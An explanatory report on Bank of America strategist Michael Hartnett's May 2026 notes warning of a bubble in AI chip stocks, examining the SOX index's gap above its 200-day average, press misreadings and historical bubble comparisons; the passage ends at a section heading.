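# Michael Hartnett's May 2026 warning of a bubble in AI chip stocks

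## What Hartnett said in May 2026

In two notes to clients in May 2026, Michael Hartnett, chief investment strategist at Bank of America, said that shares of AI chip companies had come to resemble the great stock market bubbles of the past. In the first, which the press reported on 15 May, he compared an index of chip stocks with French shares in 1720 and US technology shares in 2000. In the second, on 22 May, he discussed how much of the US stock market a few AI companies made up. He also reported that the bank's gauge of investor optimism had reached a level the bank treats as a reason to sell.

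A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what later profits can support, followed by a large fall. Nobody can be sure of one until the profits have failed to arrive and the price has dropped. Anyone warning of a bubble earlier has to argue from symptoms, as Hartnett mostly did in his two notes. Many news reports combined the notes into a single forecast that he did not make.

### Hartnett and the Flow Show

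Hartnett is an economist by training. According to Bank of America's *Expert Panelist Bio*, he worked for the fund manager Schroders in the early 1990s, joined BofA Securities, the bank's brokerage arm, in 1995 as chief economist in Japan, later ran European equity strategy from London, and has worked from New York since 2004. He advises institutions and private investors. As a strategist, he looks at whole markets, while other analysts estimate next year's earnings for companies such as Nvidia.

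Both May notes are issues of the Flow Show, Hartnett's weekly report on money moving in and out of investment funds. Bank of America's *Award Winning Global Research* lists it among the flagship reports open to clients. Other people rely on journalists who quote it and on copies that circulate on document-sharing sites. Hartnett leaves out verbs, abbreviates heavily and puts dots between half-sentences, so reporters have to fill the gaps, and they sometimes fill them differently.

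His record before 2026 was mixed. He was broadly bearish in 2023, when the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, rose 24%, according to Bloomberg's *BofA's Hartnett Says Stock Rally Is Moving Closer to Sell Signal*. But he correctly predicted that stocks outside the United States would do better in 2025, and he was also right to be bullish on commodities.

Hartnett does not use "bubble" to mean "sell". In an earlier note, he had called the seven largest US technology companies a bubble and advised clients to position for further gains. His team had studied ten stock bubbles since the start of the twentieth century and found an average rise of 244% from bottom to top. The seven had risen 223%, so they had "more to go", according to Bloomberg's *BofA's Hartnett Says Magnificent 7 Stock Bubble Is Still Growing*. He had therefore considered AI stocks a bubble for some time before the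 May notes.

### The market in the middle of May

US stocks had fallen during the war with Iran and reached their low on 30 March. Bloomberg (2026) reported that by mid-May the S&P 500 had risen 18% from that low and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had risen 29%. The PHLX Semiconductor index (SOX), the usual measure of chip stocks, tracks large chip companies traded in the United States. It rose about 70% in the same six or seven weeks. The S&P 500 stood near 7,500, a record, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had a market value (share price multiplied by number of shares) of about $5.5 trillion.

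Others noticed too. On 12 May the newsletter Opening Bell Daily reported a calculation by Bespoke Investment Group, a research firm, that the SOX was 36% above its 50-day average, a gap last seen in the dotcom years. The newsletter judged that chip companies' earnings broadly supported the enthusiasm for AI.

Stocks rose in May despite bad economic news. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel, and peace talks between the United States and Iran had stalled. US consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year before, and wholesale prices were 6% higher. Yields were above 4.5% on ten-year US government bonds and above 5% on thirty-year bonds. High yields usually hold down stock prices because they give investors a safer place to earn a return.

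### The note of 15 May

The first note, *The Bidterms* (Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues, 2026), is dated 14 May, and the press reported on it the next day. The sentence that made the headlines described the SOX as "remarkably trading 62% above 200dma", meaning its 200-day moving average. This is the mean closing price over the last 200 trading days, which investors use as a rough guide to the longer-term trend. Hartnett and his colleagues wrote that the only comparable cases were the French market at the peak of the Mississippi bubble and the Nasdaq at the peak of the dotcom bubble.

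They followed the comparison with a list that begins with "exponential price action", a rise that keeps getting steeper, and market concentration, meaning that a small group of companies holds a large share of the market's total value. The third item is "collapsing vol". Vol is volatility, the size of price swings, which analysts either measure from past prices or infer from option prices. The fourth, "stocks bossing bond yields higher", could mean either that share prices were climbing despite higher yields or that the stock boom was itself pulling yields up. They ended the list by remarking that a "melt-up", a rapid rise fed by buyers afraid of missing it, had become everyone's base case.

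On the opening page, Hartnett compared the SOX chip index with two famous historical bubbles but did not explicitly call it a bubble. The word appears there only in reference to those two episodes and in an anonymous quip about whether "a bubble can win you an election". Readers inferred from the comparison that the SOX was a bubble too, a conclusion he had left to them.

Chips were only one of several subjects in Hartnett's note. He wrote that US households' stock holdings had risen in value by about $4 trillion since January, after rising by $10 trillion in 2025. He saw this wealth as the key to a "boom loop" that only politics or the bond market could end. He wrote more about inflation than about the SOX. He warned that US consumer inflation would pass 5% by the November midterm elections if prices kept rising at the monthly pace of the past half year, and said 4% was the point "where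 risk assets get twitchy". Bloomberg's report on the note led with the inflation danger and the case for taking profits, and did not mention the 62% figure.

The bank's Bull and Bear Indicator, which scores investors' optimism from 0 to 10, had risen from 7.2 to 7.6, still below the level of 8 at which it signals investors to cut holdings. According to Newsquawk's *BofA weekly flow data shows USD 20.5bln into stocks*, the bank said the indicator could reach 8 within two weeks if fund managers ran down their cash and more money flowed into global stocks and riskier bonds.

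### The survey of 19 May

Half of that condition was met four days later. Bank of America's monthly Fund Manager Survey, which Hartnett's team also runs, recorded its largest ever one-month rise in stock holdings. Reuters' *Global fund managers boost equity allocations by record in May* (2026) attributed the rise to optimism about company earnings and hopes of lower interest rates. The share of managers holding more stocks than their benchmark exceeded the share holding fewer by 13 percentage points in April and 50 points in May. Average cash holdings fell from 4.3% to 3.9%, according to Sharecast News' *Global fund managers lift equity allocations by most on record in May* (2026).

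The managers answered between 8 and 14 May, before the first note reached the press, so their replies show what professionals thought without Hartnett's prompting. *In It to Win It* (Hartnett and Shelekhin, 2026) reported that 73% named owning chip stocks as the most crowded trade, up from 24% a month earlier. But only 11% picked an AI bubble as the biggest danger to markets, while 40% picked a second wave of inflation.

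The survey has its own sell signal, which applies when average cash falls to 4% or less. This signal is separate from the Bull and Bear Indicator, and having two has caused a lot of confusion. The bank announced one sell signal on Tuesday 19 May and a different one on Friday 22 May, each with its own historical record.

### The note of 22 May

By that Friday the indicator had risen from 7.8 to 8.0. *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026), a story on Investing.com, attributed the rise to heavy buying of technology funds, the record jump in managers' stock holdings and the fall in their cash.

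The note opens with the initial public offerings (IPOs), or first sales of shares to the public, that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing. Hartnett wrote, "Strong price action, retail mania, slumping vol … so bubbly" (quoted in Ranasinghe, 2026, *Bank Of America Says Mega IPOs Will Add Into The Bubble*). "Retail mania", a rush of buying by ordinary investors, had not been on the previous week's list. He calculated that the three companies and the ten largest AI stocks would together make up about 48% of the US market, a larger share than the leading stocks held in the bubbles of the 1920s, 1970s, 1980s and 1990s.

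This argument is separate from the one about the SOX, and either could be alarming without the other. The 62% describes how fast chip stocks had risen, while the 48% describes how large a group of companies would be after three listings that had not yet happened. Several companies in the group make no chips. Chips came up again mainly as a source of inflation. Hartnett, Shelekhin and colleagues (2026) noted in *Ground Control to Major TAM* that South Korea's semiconductor export prices had risen 148% in a year.

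Hartnett said a surge in bond yields was "how booms/bubbles end", having also pointed to the bond market the week before. He suggested two exchange-traded funds as gauges. A drop to $120 in a fund of biotechnology stocks would mean yields were still soaring, while a rise above $85 in a fund of retail stocks would mean the shock from bonds had been put off.

### Where the 2–3% comes from

According to the same note, the Bull and Bear Indicator had given 17 sell signals since 2002, and global stocks had lost 2–3% on average over the two to three months that followed. That figure is an average of past outcomes for stocks worldwide, and the indicator measures investors' optimism, with no special connection to semiconductors. The 2–3% is the figure most often misread, because next to the comparison with 1720 and 2000 it can look like Hartnett's estimate of how far chip stocks would fall.

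A fall of 2–3% seems suspiciously small as a forecast from someone who believed the SOX was repeating the dotcom crash. The S&P 500 fell about 49% after the dotcom peak, according to Jackson (2026) in *AI mega-IPOs could push US market concentration past every bubble*.

The bank published three such averages within eight days, and they are easy to confuse.

| What had happened | What stocks then did | Over | Past cases | Reported by |
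|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull and Bear Indicator reached 8 | Global stocks fell 2–3% on average | Two to three months | 17 since 2002 | Jackson |
| Fund managers' cash fell to 4% or less | Global stocks fell 1% (median) | Four weeks | 24 since 2011 | Sharecast News |
| US consumer inflation first passed 4% | S&P 500 fell 3.5%, then 6.6% on average | Three months, six months | 11 since 1934 | Jackson |

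None of the three is about chip stocks, and in May the inflation threshold still lay ahead.

### What he told clients to do

His advice was milder than the historical parallels suggested. In the first note he expected "bull capitulation", when the last doubters give in and buy, to be complete within a few weeks, which made early June "ripe for taking some off table". That means selling part of a holding that has gained, rather than all of it. The dates he gave for caution were an OPEC meeting, the start of the football World Cup, the G7 summit, and the Federal Reserve's first rate-setting meeting under its new chair, Kevin Warsh. Newsquawk's *BofA FMS (May)* (2026) records that the bank repeated the early-June suggestion with the survey.

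Hartnett moved the timing up in the second note. With everyone already optimistic and yields breaking higher, he wrote, the position "suggests some profit taking here". He added a qualification that drew as much attention as the signal: "no one cutting longs in stocks before historic IPOs and big top". Longs are holdings that gain when prices rise. Read plainly, the remark means he thought other investors would hold on until the big share sales were done, whatever the indicator showed, and that the market's peak would come later. This is slightly awkward alongside the advice to take profits, but the two are compatible because a client can sell while others are still buying.

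He also favored consumer stocks as the best purchase for after the bubble, and he thought the best AI investment would be small companies that adopt the technology and use it to break up monopolies. He still believed in emerging markets and commodities as long-term investments. None of these reports includes a target price for the SOX or a date for a crash.

### What the press added

In Hartnett's remark about the IPOs, the words "big top" run straight into "Policy tightening will come after CPI hits 4-5%" (CPI is the consumer price index). The capital P suggests that a full stop is missing and that "big top" means a peak in the market. Jackson read the words together and reported that "big top policy tightening" would follow, a phrase with no obvious meaning. According to the Investing.com story, Hartnett's team sees a case for profit-taking, "just not yet". Hartnett had written "here",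 and the reporter's wording turns his observation about other people's reluctance into advice to wait.

Other changes made the warning sound more absolute. Ranasinghe quoted Hartnett's list of surpassed bubbles but stopped before his exception, the railway stocks of the 1880s, which held an even larger share of the market. *BofA raises red flag on SpaceX, OpenAI IPOs* (2026), a story from TheStreet that ran in the Miami Herald, went further and treated 48% as a level that every great bubble of the past century had reached before it burst. Hartnett actually said that the AI companies might reach 48% and that those earlier bubbles had peaked below it.

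The website Parameter covered the sell signal and the concentration figure under a headline about a "rare" warning. The signal was not especially rare, since it had appeared 17 times in 24 years, and the previous one was recent. *The bulls are too bullish* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the same indicator had jumped from 7.9 to 8.5 in December 2025.

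## How far chip stocks stood above their 200-day average

The 62% in Hartnett's first note compares chip stocks only with their own recent prices. Earnings, sales and estimates of what the companies are worth do not enter into it. Anyone with ten months of closing prices can do the sum:

gap = price / 200-day average − 1

At 62%, the SOX stood at 1.62 times its average.

### Why the average lags

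The 200-day average gives each of the last 200 closing prices the same weight, so a price from last autumn counts as much as yesterday's. When an index rises in a straight line, the average equals the index's level about 100 trading days earlier, or nearly five months. A fast rise opens a gap between the index and its average almost at once, because each new price makes up only one part in 200 of the average.

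Suppose an index stays at 100 for 168 trading days and then climbs evenly to 170 over the next 32. (The SOX rose about 70% in the 32 trading days between 30 March and 14 May.) The index's closes during the climb exceed 100 by a total of 1,155 points, which raises the 200-day average by only 5.8 points, to 105.8. The index therefore ends 170 / 105.8 − 1, or about 61%, above its 200-day average, very close to Hartnett's figure.

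If the index stays at 170 for 100 days, a price of 170 enters the average each day and a price of 100 drops out, so the average rises by 0.35 points a day. After 100 days, the average has reached 140.8 and the gap has shrunk to about 21%. After 200 days at 170, the gap is zero, even though the price hasn't fallen. To close the original gap immediately, the price would have to fall by 38%.

StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher* made the same point about the SOX in April, saying the gap could "correct through time". Falling prices did close some of the gap, though. The SOX lost more than 18% between 22 June and 7 July, according to E*TRADE's *Chips and dips* (2026).

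The SOX touched 3,388 in April 2025 and closed at 10,514 on 24 April 2026. In between, it fell more than 16% from a February high to a March low, then gained 41% in four weeks. Its 200-day average was rising for much of that time, and the index was already above it when the spring rally began.

An index that tripled over a year at a constant percentage rate would end the year about 50% above its 200-day average. The SOX roughly tripled in the year to 24 April and stood 48% above its average that day. A sudden jump from a flat base can produce much the same gap, so the gap alone is not enough to tell a jump from a steady climb, and the SOX's rise included some of each.

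### The readings from April to June

The SOX stood 48% above its 200-day average on 24 April, the earliest of this spring's widely published figures. That was already well beyond the 36% gap Hartnett had remarked on in March 2024, as Benzinga's *Semiconductor Mania Surges Past Dot-Com Bubble's Peak* reported. By 7 May, market commentators were joking about the gap. In *Knocking on Giddy's Door*, Meisler (2026) asked whether anyone was left who could not quote it.

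Before Hartnett used the 62% figure, Real Investment Advice's *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* (2026) reported that SOXX, a fund that holds much the same shares as the SOX, had closed 62% above its 200-day average on 8 May. SOXX was also 34% above its 50-day average, close to the 36% that Bespoke calculated for the SOX a few days later.

Hartnett's note dated 14 May put the SOX itself 62% above its 200-day average. Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Contextualizing Downside in Semis* (2026) recorded that a separate index of chip stocks fell 3% on Friday 15 May and 4% on Monday 18 May. If the SOX fell by the same amounts, its gap above the average was down to about 50% by Monday evening, while headlines about the 62% figure were still circulating. At a gap of 62%, each 1% fall in price reduces the gap by about 1.6 percentage points.

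The fall did not last. Around the start of June, ByteTree's *Flying on Semiconductors* put the SOX 65% above its average and said it "looks like a bubble". Buchbinder and Booe (2026) put the figure for 25 June at 64% in *Has Stock Market Exuberance Become Irrational?*, a commentary for the brokerage firm LPL Financial. They used a 40-week average, which covers almost the same period but takes one price a week.

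Buchbinder and Booe compared the index to a rubber band, which can stretch further but usually not for long. The comparison illustrates the tension but leaves out that the 200-day average also moves. It rises towards the price each day that the index closes above the old close dropping out of the average.

The size of the gap also depends on the index. On 3 June, Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Now Could Be the Time to Buy These 2 ETFS* (2026) put SMH, another large chip fund, a little more than 50% above its 200-day average, when the SOX was about 65% above its own. The difference probably comes from Nvidia, which has a larger weight in SMH. Nvidia had risen 140% from its April 2025 low, while AMD had risen roughly 450% and Micron nearly 1,000%, according to Real Investment Advice. The figure of 62% above trend for chip stocks therefore reflects how one index weights them.

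### Why chip stocks stray further than the whole market

ByteTree put the SOX 65% above its 200-day average and the World Index of shares in developed countries 9.6% above its own, a gap it called "not extreme". The SOX's gap was nearly seven times as large, but a fair comparison has to account for chip indexes normally straying further from their averages than broad indexes do.

A broad index holds banks, drug makers, oil companies and retailers, and on most days some rise while others fall. The companies in the SOX depend on much the same demand, so their shares tend to move together. Many of those shares are also volatile individually. ByteTree listed annual volatility of 79% for Micron and 72% for AMD over the previous 30 weeks, compared with 19% for Procter & Gamble and 14% for Berkshire Hathaway.

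Every daily return of the past 200 days contributes to the gap between an index and its 200-day average. Recent returns have nearly full weight, and those about to drop out of the average have almost none. If daily returns were independent and averaged zero, the gap would have a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from zero) of about 8.1 times that of the daily returns. An index with daily volatility of 1% would then typically stand about 8% from its average, and one with daily volatility of 4% would stand about 33% from it.

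Dividing each gap by that typical gap makes calm and volatile indexes comparable. Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Technology* (2026) gives a daily standard deviation of 0.81% for the S&P 500 over the three months to 20 July, and reports that SMH was more than four times as volatile. Xtollo's *Whiplash Without Direction* (2026) gives the SOX's volatility over ten-day periods as an annual rate, which is about 16 times the daily rate. The annual rate was in the mid-30s percent through early May, nearly 95% on 18 June and in the high 70s at the end of June.

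| Index and date | Gap | Daily volatility used | Typical gap | Gap as a multiple of typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Index, start of June | 9.6% | 0.81% (S&P 500) | 6.6% | 1.5 |
| SOX, start of June | 65% | 3.2% (four times the S&P 500) | 26% | 2.5 |
| SOX, mid-May | 62% | 2.2% (early May) | 18% | 3.5 |
| SOX, 25 June | 64% | 4.9% to 6.0% (late June) | 40% to 49% | 1.3 to 1.6 |

On this scale, the SOX was still considerably more stretched than the World Index at the start of June, but by a factor of 1.7 rather than nearly seven.

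The last two rows give some reason to distrust the volatility adjustment. The gap was almost the same in mid-May and on 25 June, but the adjusted figure fell by more than half because chip stocks had become more volatile, not safer. Xtollo calculated that the SOX moved by an average of 4.1% a day in June, almost double its pace in April and May. Dividing by recent volatility makes the same gap look less unusual when the market is more unstable.

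A smooth rally can cause the opposite error. Analysts usually measure volatility as the scatter of daily returns around their own mean, so an index that rose exactly 1.7% every day would gain about 70% in 32 days and show zero volatility. The mid-30s reading for early May may therefore be too low, which would make the multiple of 3.5 too high. A window of several years would avoid both problems, but it would include periods when chip companies were different businesses. The multiples also can't be used to estimate the odds of a crash, because share prices make very large moves far more often than they would under a bell curve.

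At 62%, the SOX was further above its 200-day average than usual, even assuming the highest volatility in the table. But comparing that raw percentage with a calmer index's exaggerates how unusual it was, and comparisons with the French market of 1720 or the Nasdaq of 2000 need the same caution.

### What followed earlier surges

Buchbinder and Booe counted only one earlier time when the SOX reached a gap of 64%, late in the dotcom boom. One case is too few to show what usually follows, so analysts who wanted a track record used broader criteria. Some looked for other signs of a very fast rise in chip stocks, and others for large gaps outside the chip industry.

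A common substitute for distance from the 200-day average is the relative strength index (RSI), which runs from 0 to 100 and gives, roughly, the share of an index's recent daily movement that was upward. On 24 April the SOX had a 14-day RSI of 85.1 and a 5-day RSI of 98.7, the highest 5-day reading in its history. In FXStreet's *SOX hits extreme overbought levels*, the analyst Arnout Ter Schure searched the period since 1994 for 14-day readings above 83.5 and 5-day readings above 95. The index passed both levels on three occasions and only one level on three others, and he pooled all six.

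CNBC did something similar for SMH, and Stocktwits' *AI Mania Drives Large-Cap Chip ETF To Unusual Overbought Levels* relayed its finding that the fund's RSI had passed 80 only three times before. A third approach counts consecutive days of gains. The SOX rose for 17 straight trading days up to 23 April. index.vn's *Semiconductor index extends 17-day winning streak to 32-year high* counted nine streaks of at least nine days in the index's history, and AllMind AI's *Semiconductor Stocks Are on a Historic 32-Year Run*, a summary of a press article, gave the average returns that followed.

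Schaeffer's also used moving averages, but across a wider group of 34 funds that each cover one sector or commodity. It found 16 earlier cases of a fund 50% above its 200-day average, and more than 30 of a fund 25% above its 50-day average.

| Starting point | Earlier cases | First weeks | Three to six months | One year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOX, extreme RSI | 6 | −7% | +15% ("intermediate term") | −8% | FXStreet |
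| SMH, RSI above 80 | 3 | not given | Loss in all three at six months | Loss in all three | Stocktwits |
| SOX, nine or more rises in a row | 9 | +3.4% | +8.4%, then +13.1% | +28.1% | AllMind AI |
| Sector funds, 50% above 200-day average | 16 | −0.6% | +15%, then +22% | +18% | Schaeffer's Investment Research |
| Sector funds, 25% above 50-day average | More than 30 | −3% | +13% at six months | More than +35% | Schaeffer's Investment Research |

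The studies' results are most similar for the first few weeks, when returns were mostly poor. After a year, returns range from a loss to a gain of more than a third, so a reader could support almost any view of chip stocks by choosing a single row.

The six RSI cases show how much one event can matter. After the 1998 reading, the SOX did the reverse of what it did after the others. Without 1998, the average return is +25% in the intermediate term and −26% after a year. Working back from the two sets of averages, the 1998 case must have brought a loss of about 35% and then a gain of about 80% over the full year. That single case moves the one-year average by 18 points. (FXStreet's article prints the one-year average for all six as plus 8%, but its other figures give minus 8%, which Ter Schure used afterwards.)

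Ter Schure also chose his two cut-offs just below the readings of 24 April, and he included cases that passed only one of them to expand his list from three cases to six. Different cut-offs would have produced a different list. His pattern held at first. *Semiconductor Index Outlook* (Ter Schure, 2026) reported on 26 May that the SOX had lost 6.7% by 28 April and had then risen to about 21% above its late-April high. The loss he expected after a year was not yet due.

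The three SMH losses are weak evidence because a coin tossed three times has a one in eight chance of coming up tails every time. The losses ranged from half the fund's value in the year after the 2021 reading to 5% in the year after June 2024. *Semiconductor Stocks Are at an Inflection Point*, from the investment newsletter publisher Stansberry Research, found that chip stocks gained an average of 19% in the year after very large rallies, compared with their usual 15%. But they rose in only half of those cases, and hardly any of the years came close to the average because they were either very good or very bad.

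Schaeffer's larger sample has a different weakness, which its analyst acknowledged. Most of the 16 cases were funds of gold, silver, other metals or oil. The others were funds of solar companies in 2013 and of retailers and regional banks in early 2021, so none was a chip fund. Four of the cases were too recent to have a one-year return.

In the remaining 12 cases, an investor who bought the S&P 500 on the same dates would also have earned 18% on average over the following year, with a gain every time, and would have beaten the stretched fund in two out of three. A few big winners raised the funds' average.

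### What research finds about moving averages

Financial economists have studied this gap with far more data, and their main result goes against the intuition behind Hartnett's comparison. *Stock Return Predictability* (Avramov, Kaplanski and Subrahmanyam, 2018) followed 8,367 US companies from 1977 to 2015. Each month it divided every share's 21-day average by its 200-day average and sorted the shares into ten groups by that ratio. Shares with the lowest ratios returned 0.84% in the following month, and those with the highest returned 1.92%. The top group's lead grew by about 7 percentage points over the next five months, and the gains had not reversed even after two years.

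Their explanation is anchoring, which means relying too heavily on a familiar number. Investors have the long-run average in mind, so when good news pushes a share far above it, they hesitate to pay the full new value, and the price catches up over the following months. If that is right, a large gap is on average a sign that buyers have reacted too little, whereas in a bubble they have reacted too much. As evidence for anchoring, the researchers found that shares rose considerably more after good earnings news if they were already far above their average than if they were far below it.

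*Moving average distance as a predictor of equity returns*, the later, published version by Avramov, Kaplanski and Subrahmanyam, weights companies by size and reports a profit of around 9% a year after adjusting for risk. More of that profit came from buying shares with large positive gaps than from betting against those with negative ones.

Comparing companies with one another doesn't show whether a whole sector is due for a fall, so the 2018 paper tested a rule on the US market and on 12 industries. The rule was to hold shares when the ratio was above a threshold and Treasury bills otherwise. Between 2001 and 2015 it earned roughly 5% to 7% a year more than its exposure to the market would explain.

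In *Market timing with moving average distance*, Abudy, Kaplanski and Mugerman (2024) found a similar result for national stock indexes, with profits that did not reverse in the long run. According to LeCompte's *Distance Between Fast and Slow Price SMAs and Country Stock Index Returns*, they tested buying the indexes furthest above their long-term averages and betting against those furthest below, using 92 national indexes from 1980 to 2020. An investor who followed either method in May 2026 would have held on to chip stocks.

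Studies disagree about how useful moving averages are as signals. Glabadanidis (2015), in *Market Timing With Moving Averages*, reported that a moving-average rule beat holding shares by 3% to 7% a year after adjusting for risk and trading costs. Zakamulin (2018), in *Revisiting the Profitability of Market Timing with Moving Averages*, attributed that performance to look-ahead bias, meaning that the simulated investor traded on information a real one would not yet have had. *Algorithmic Trading Strategy Development and Optimisation* (2026) reports slightly higher returns over the next month for stocks below their 200-day average than for those above it. But Neely, Rapach and colleagues found that technical signals, including moving-average rules, improved forecasts of the overall US market's return.

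The length of the average also matters. Ko, Wang and Yang (2025) measured the gap to a 10-day average in *Short-Term Moving Average Distance and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* and concluded that investors overreact to eye-catching price moves. Investors can overreact over days and underreact over months, which would fit the pattern in several of the smaller studies, where a setback in the first weeks came before further gains.

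The favorable findings, however, come almost entirely from gaps much smaller than the SOX's in May. Avramov and his co-authors set their thresholds at 10%, 20% and 30% for single shares, and at 2.5% and 5% for the market and industries, because indexes stray less from their averages. Their ratio also moves less sharply than Hartnett's because it uses a 21-day average instead of the latest price. In the worked example above, it would show a gap of 40% instead of 61%, but 40% is still eight times their highest threshold for an industry.

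## The comparison with 1720, 1929, 1987 and 2000

Hartnett and colleagues took their comparison with France in 1720 and the Nasdaq in 2000 from a table of past bubbles that goes back to 1700. On average, those bubbles peaked about 35% above their 200-day averages. The Nasdaq Composite stood about 55% above its 200-day average in March 2000, and the French market reportedly stood 73% above its own in 1720. The SOX's 62% lies between those two figures, so some retellings left out the Nasdaq and gave France as the only comparable case.

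Hartnett's benchmark had risen since he last used it. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that his ten bubbles since the start of the twentieth century had typically ended 29% above the 200-day average. If 29% was the mean, adding France in 1720 at 73% would raise it to 33%, so that one case could account for most of the increase. In 2025 the benchmark also helped support his case for further gains, because the seven largest technology companies were then only 20% above their 200-day average.

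### Four peaks and what followed

| Peak | Index | Gap at the peak | Later fall | From peak to low | Back at the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1720 | French shares | 73% (reported) | About 90% | About a year | Never |
| September 1929 | Dow Jones | About 19% (estimate) | 89% | Nearly three years | After 25 years |
| August 1987 | Dow Jones | About 21% (estimate) | 36% | Eight weeks | After two years |
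| March 2000 | Nasdaq Composite | 55% | 78% | Two and a half years | After 15 years |

The estimates for 1929 and 1987 use the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies. It closed at 381 on 3 September 1929, when its average over the previous 200 trading days was roughly 320. On 25 August 1987 it closed at 2,722, compared with a 200-day average of roughly 2,250. Both averages are estimated from monthly price levels, so the gaps could be off by a percentage point or two, and Hartnett may have used a different index.

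The size of the gap is a poor guide to the size of the fall. The Dow was about a fifth above its average at its peaks in both 1929 and 1987, yet it lost almost nine tenths of its value after the 1929 peak and was back at its old level two years after the 1987 one. The 1929 crash, the worst in US history, began from a gap well below the 35% average. In March 2024 the SOX had a gap almost twice as large as the Dow's in 1929.

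### How the Mississippi Bubble worked

When Louis XIV died in 1715, the French state was nearly bankrupt. John Law, a Scottish financier, persuaded the regent to let him open a bank in Paris the following year. It issued paper notes that holders could exchange for coin, and the government accepted the notes as tax payments. In 1717 Law founded a company with a monopoly on trade with French Louisiana, the territory around the Mississippi. By 1719 it had absorbed France's other overseas trading companies, and it later acquired the right to mint coins and collect taxes.

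The company then offered to take over the national debt and sold new shares to raise the money. The state's creditors, once paid off, had cash to reinvest and few better investments than the company's shares. Buyers could pay in instalments, so a small deposit secured a whole share. Law's bank, by then the royal bank, printed notes and lent them to shareholders, with their shares as security. Borrowers used the notes to buy more shares, which pushed up the price and allowed shareholders to borrow more. The share price rose from about 500 livres at the start of 1719 to about 10,000 by December.

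Early in 1720 some shareholders sold and asked the bank for coin, but the bank had issued notes worth far more than the metal it held. Law then limited how much coin anyone could own, and in March the bank began buying shares at a fixed price of 9,000 livres. It paid with newly printed notes, so supporting the share price weakened the currency.

In May the government announced it would cut the value of shares and notes in stages. Public anger forced it to withdraw the plan within days, but trust in the notes did not return, and they ended up worthless. Shares fell to about 2,000 livres by September and 1,000 by December, when Law fled the country.

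The reported gap of 73% is lower than one would expect from this history. A share that rises twentyfold in a year at a constant rate ends the year about 160% above its 200-day average. The price levelled off in the winter of 1719–20, which let the average rise closer to it and may explain some of the difference. The data are also poor. Paris had no official stock exchange until 1724, and people traded the shares in the street. Any index of French shares for 1720 is a modern reconstruction in which one company makes up nearly the whole market.

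### What the chip rally has in common with it

The 1719 rise in France and the rise in AI chip stocks both began with a business whose future was hard to value. Nobody in Paris knew what Louisiana would yield, and it was uncertain in 2026 how much customers would eventually pay for AI. Both rises also made shareholders richer on paper, which supported further spending. Hartnett's "boom loop", in which stock market wealth keeps the US economy going, is a milder version of what happened in France.

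The French bubble worked very differently, though, because Law ran both the company that sold the shares and the bank that created the money to buy them. No chip company can create dollars. Investors can borrow to buy chip stocks, but they must repay their lenders in a currency those companies do not control. The French collapse began when people tried to exchange their notes for coin, and Nvidia shares carry no similar promise of redemption. A chip crash would need another trigger, such as customers cutting their orders.

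The Mississippi company also earned little from Louisiana relative to its share price. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study that applies several bubble tests to AI, cites Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter. Investors in May 2026 were buying into an established business, though revenue of that kind did not necessarily justify the price of chip stocks.

### 1929, 1987 and 2000

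In 1929 many Americans held shares bought largely with borrowed money. When prices fell, brokers demanded repayment and customers had to sell, which pushed prices down further. The Dow lost nearly half its value by mid-November, and Real Investment Advice puts the whole decline at nearly 89% by 1932. By then thousands of banks had failed and the Depression had wiped out much of companies' profits. A price chart from September 1929 could not have shown those later events, so it is hard to credit the gap with predicting the 89% decline.

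The crash of 1987 was faster and did much less lasting harm. On 19 October the Dow fell almost 23%, still its largest one-day loss, as funds that used computer programs to limit their losses all sold into a falling market. The Federal Reserve promised to lend to banks, and no recession followed. *10 Biggest US Stock Market Bubbles Ranked* (2026) puts the decline at 23% and the recovery at 1.8 years. The 23% figure matches the one-day loss, but the Dow fell 36% from its August peak.

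The dotcom crash is the most recent of the four and the closest in industry, since chip companies were part of the boom that preceded it. The internet became as important as its promoters had said, but people who bought shares at the top still did badly. Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic, did not regain its 2000 peak share price until December 2025.

Others drew similar parallels. According to Fortune (2026), Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said in June that his bubble indicators were close to their 1929 and 2000 levels but had not reached them. The economist Owen Lamont wrote that 2026 looked like 1999. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, was reminded of 1972, 1986, 2000 and 2007. Dimon's list and Hartnett's two closest cases have only 2000 in common, which suggests that people have a lot of freedom in choosing precedents.

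### A sector against whole markets

Jonathan Krinsky, chief market technician at the brokerage BTIG, noted that the SOX had stood more than 100% above its 200-day average in March 2000. That is a closer precedent than the Nasdaq or France, and the SOX was much further above its average then than in May 2026.

A rough calculation supports Krinsky's figure. In *Liftoff or Top?*, the market commentator Meisler (2026) recalled that the SOX nearly doubled in the last six weeks before its 2000 peak. Had the index been flat before then, that rise alone would have opened a gap of about 80%. But it had been climbing since late 1999, when it stood at around 500, so a gap of more than 100% is plausible.

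Hartnett's claim holds only if it is fair to compare a sector with whole markets, which normally stray less from their averages. The Nasdaq Composite contained thousands of companies in 2000, including banks and drug makers, while the SOX contains 30, all in the chip business.

The French comparison has the reverse problem, because the French market of 1720 was practically one company. A single share in 2026 would be a fairer match, and some had risen much faster than the SOX. Phillips (2026), in *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears*, reported that the memory-chip maker Micron had gained 986% in a year. A share that rises that much at a constant rate ends the year about 124% above its 200-day average, compared with the 73% reported for France.

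The evidence supports a narrower claim, that chip stocks were further above their average than at any time since the dotcom boom. In early June, guests on a podcast that Phillips covered said the SOX was 69% above its average and called this unprecedented in 25 years, a period just too short to include March 2000.

The 62% gap alone also does not show whether the spring of 2026 resembled the peak of that boom or an earlier stage, since an index on its way to a gap of 100% has to pass 62% first. When Meisler posted the six-week figure on social media, far more of those who replied likened the rally to the autumn of 1998 or the middle of 1999, when most of the gains were still to come. Meisler found that the two charts matched fairly well until late 1999 and early 2026. The SOX then had only tiny setbacks before its final surge in 2000, whereas in early 2026 it fell by nearly 20% before surging.

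### Steep rises that did not end in a crash

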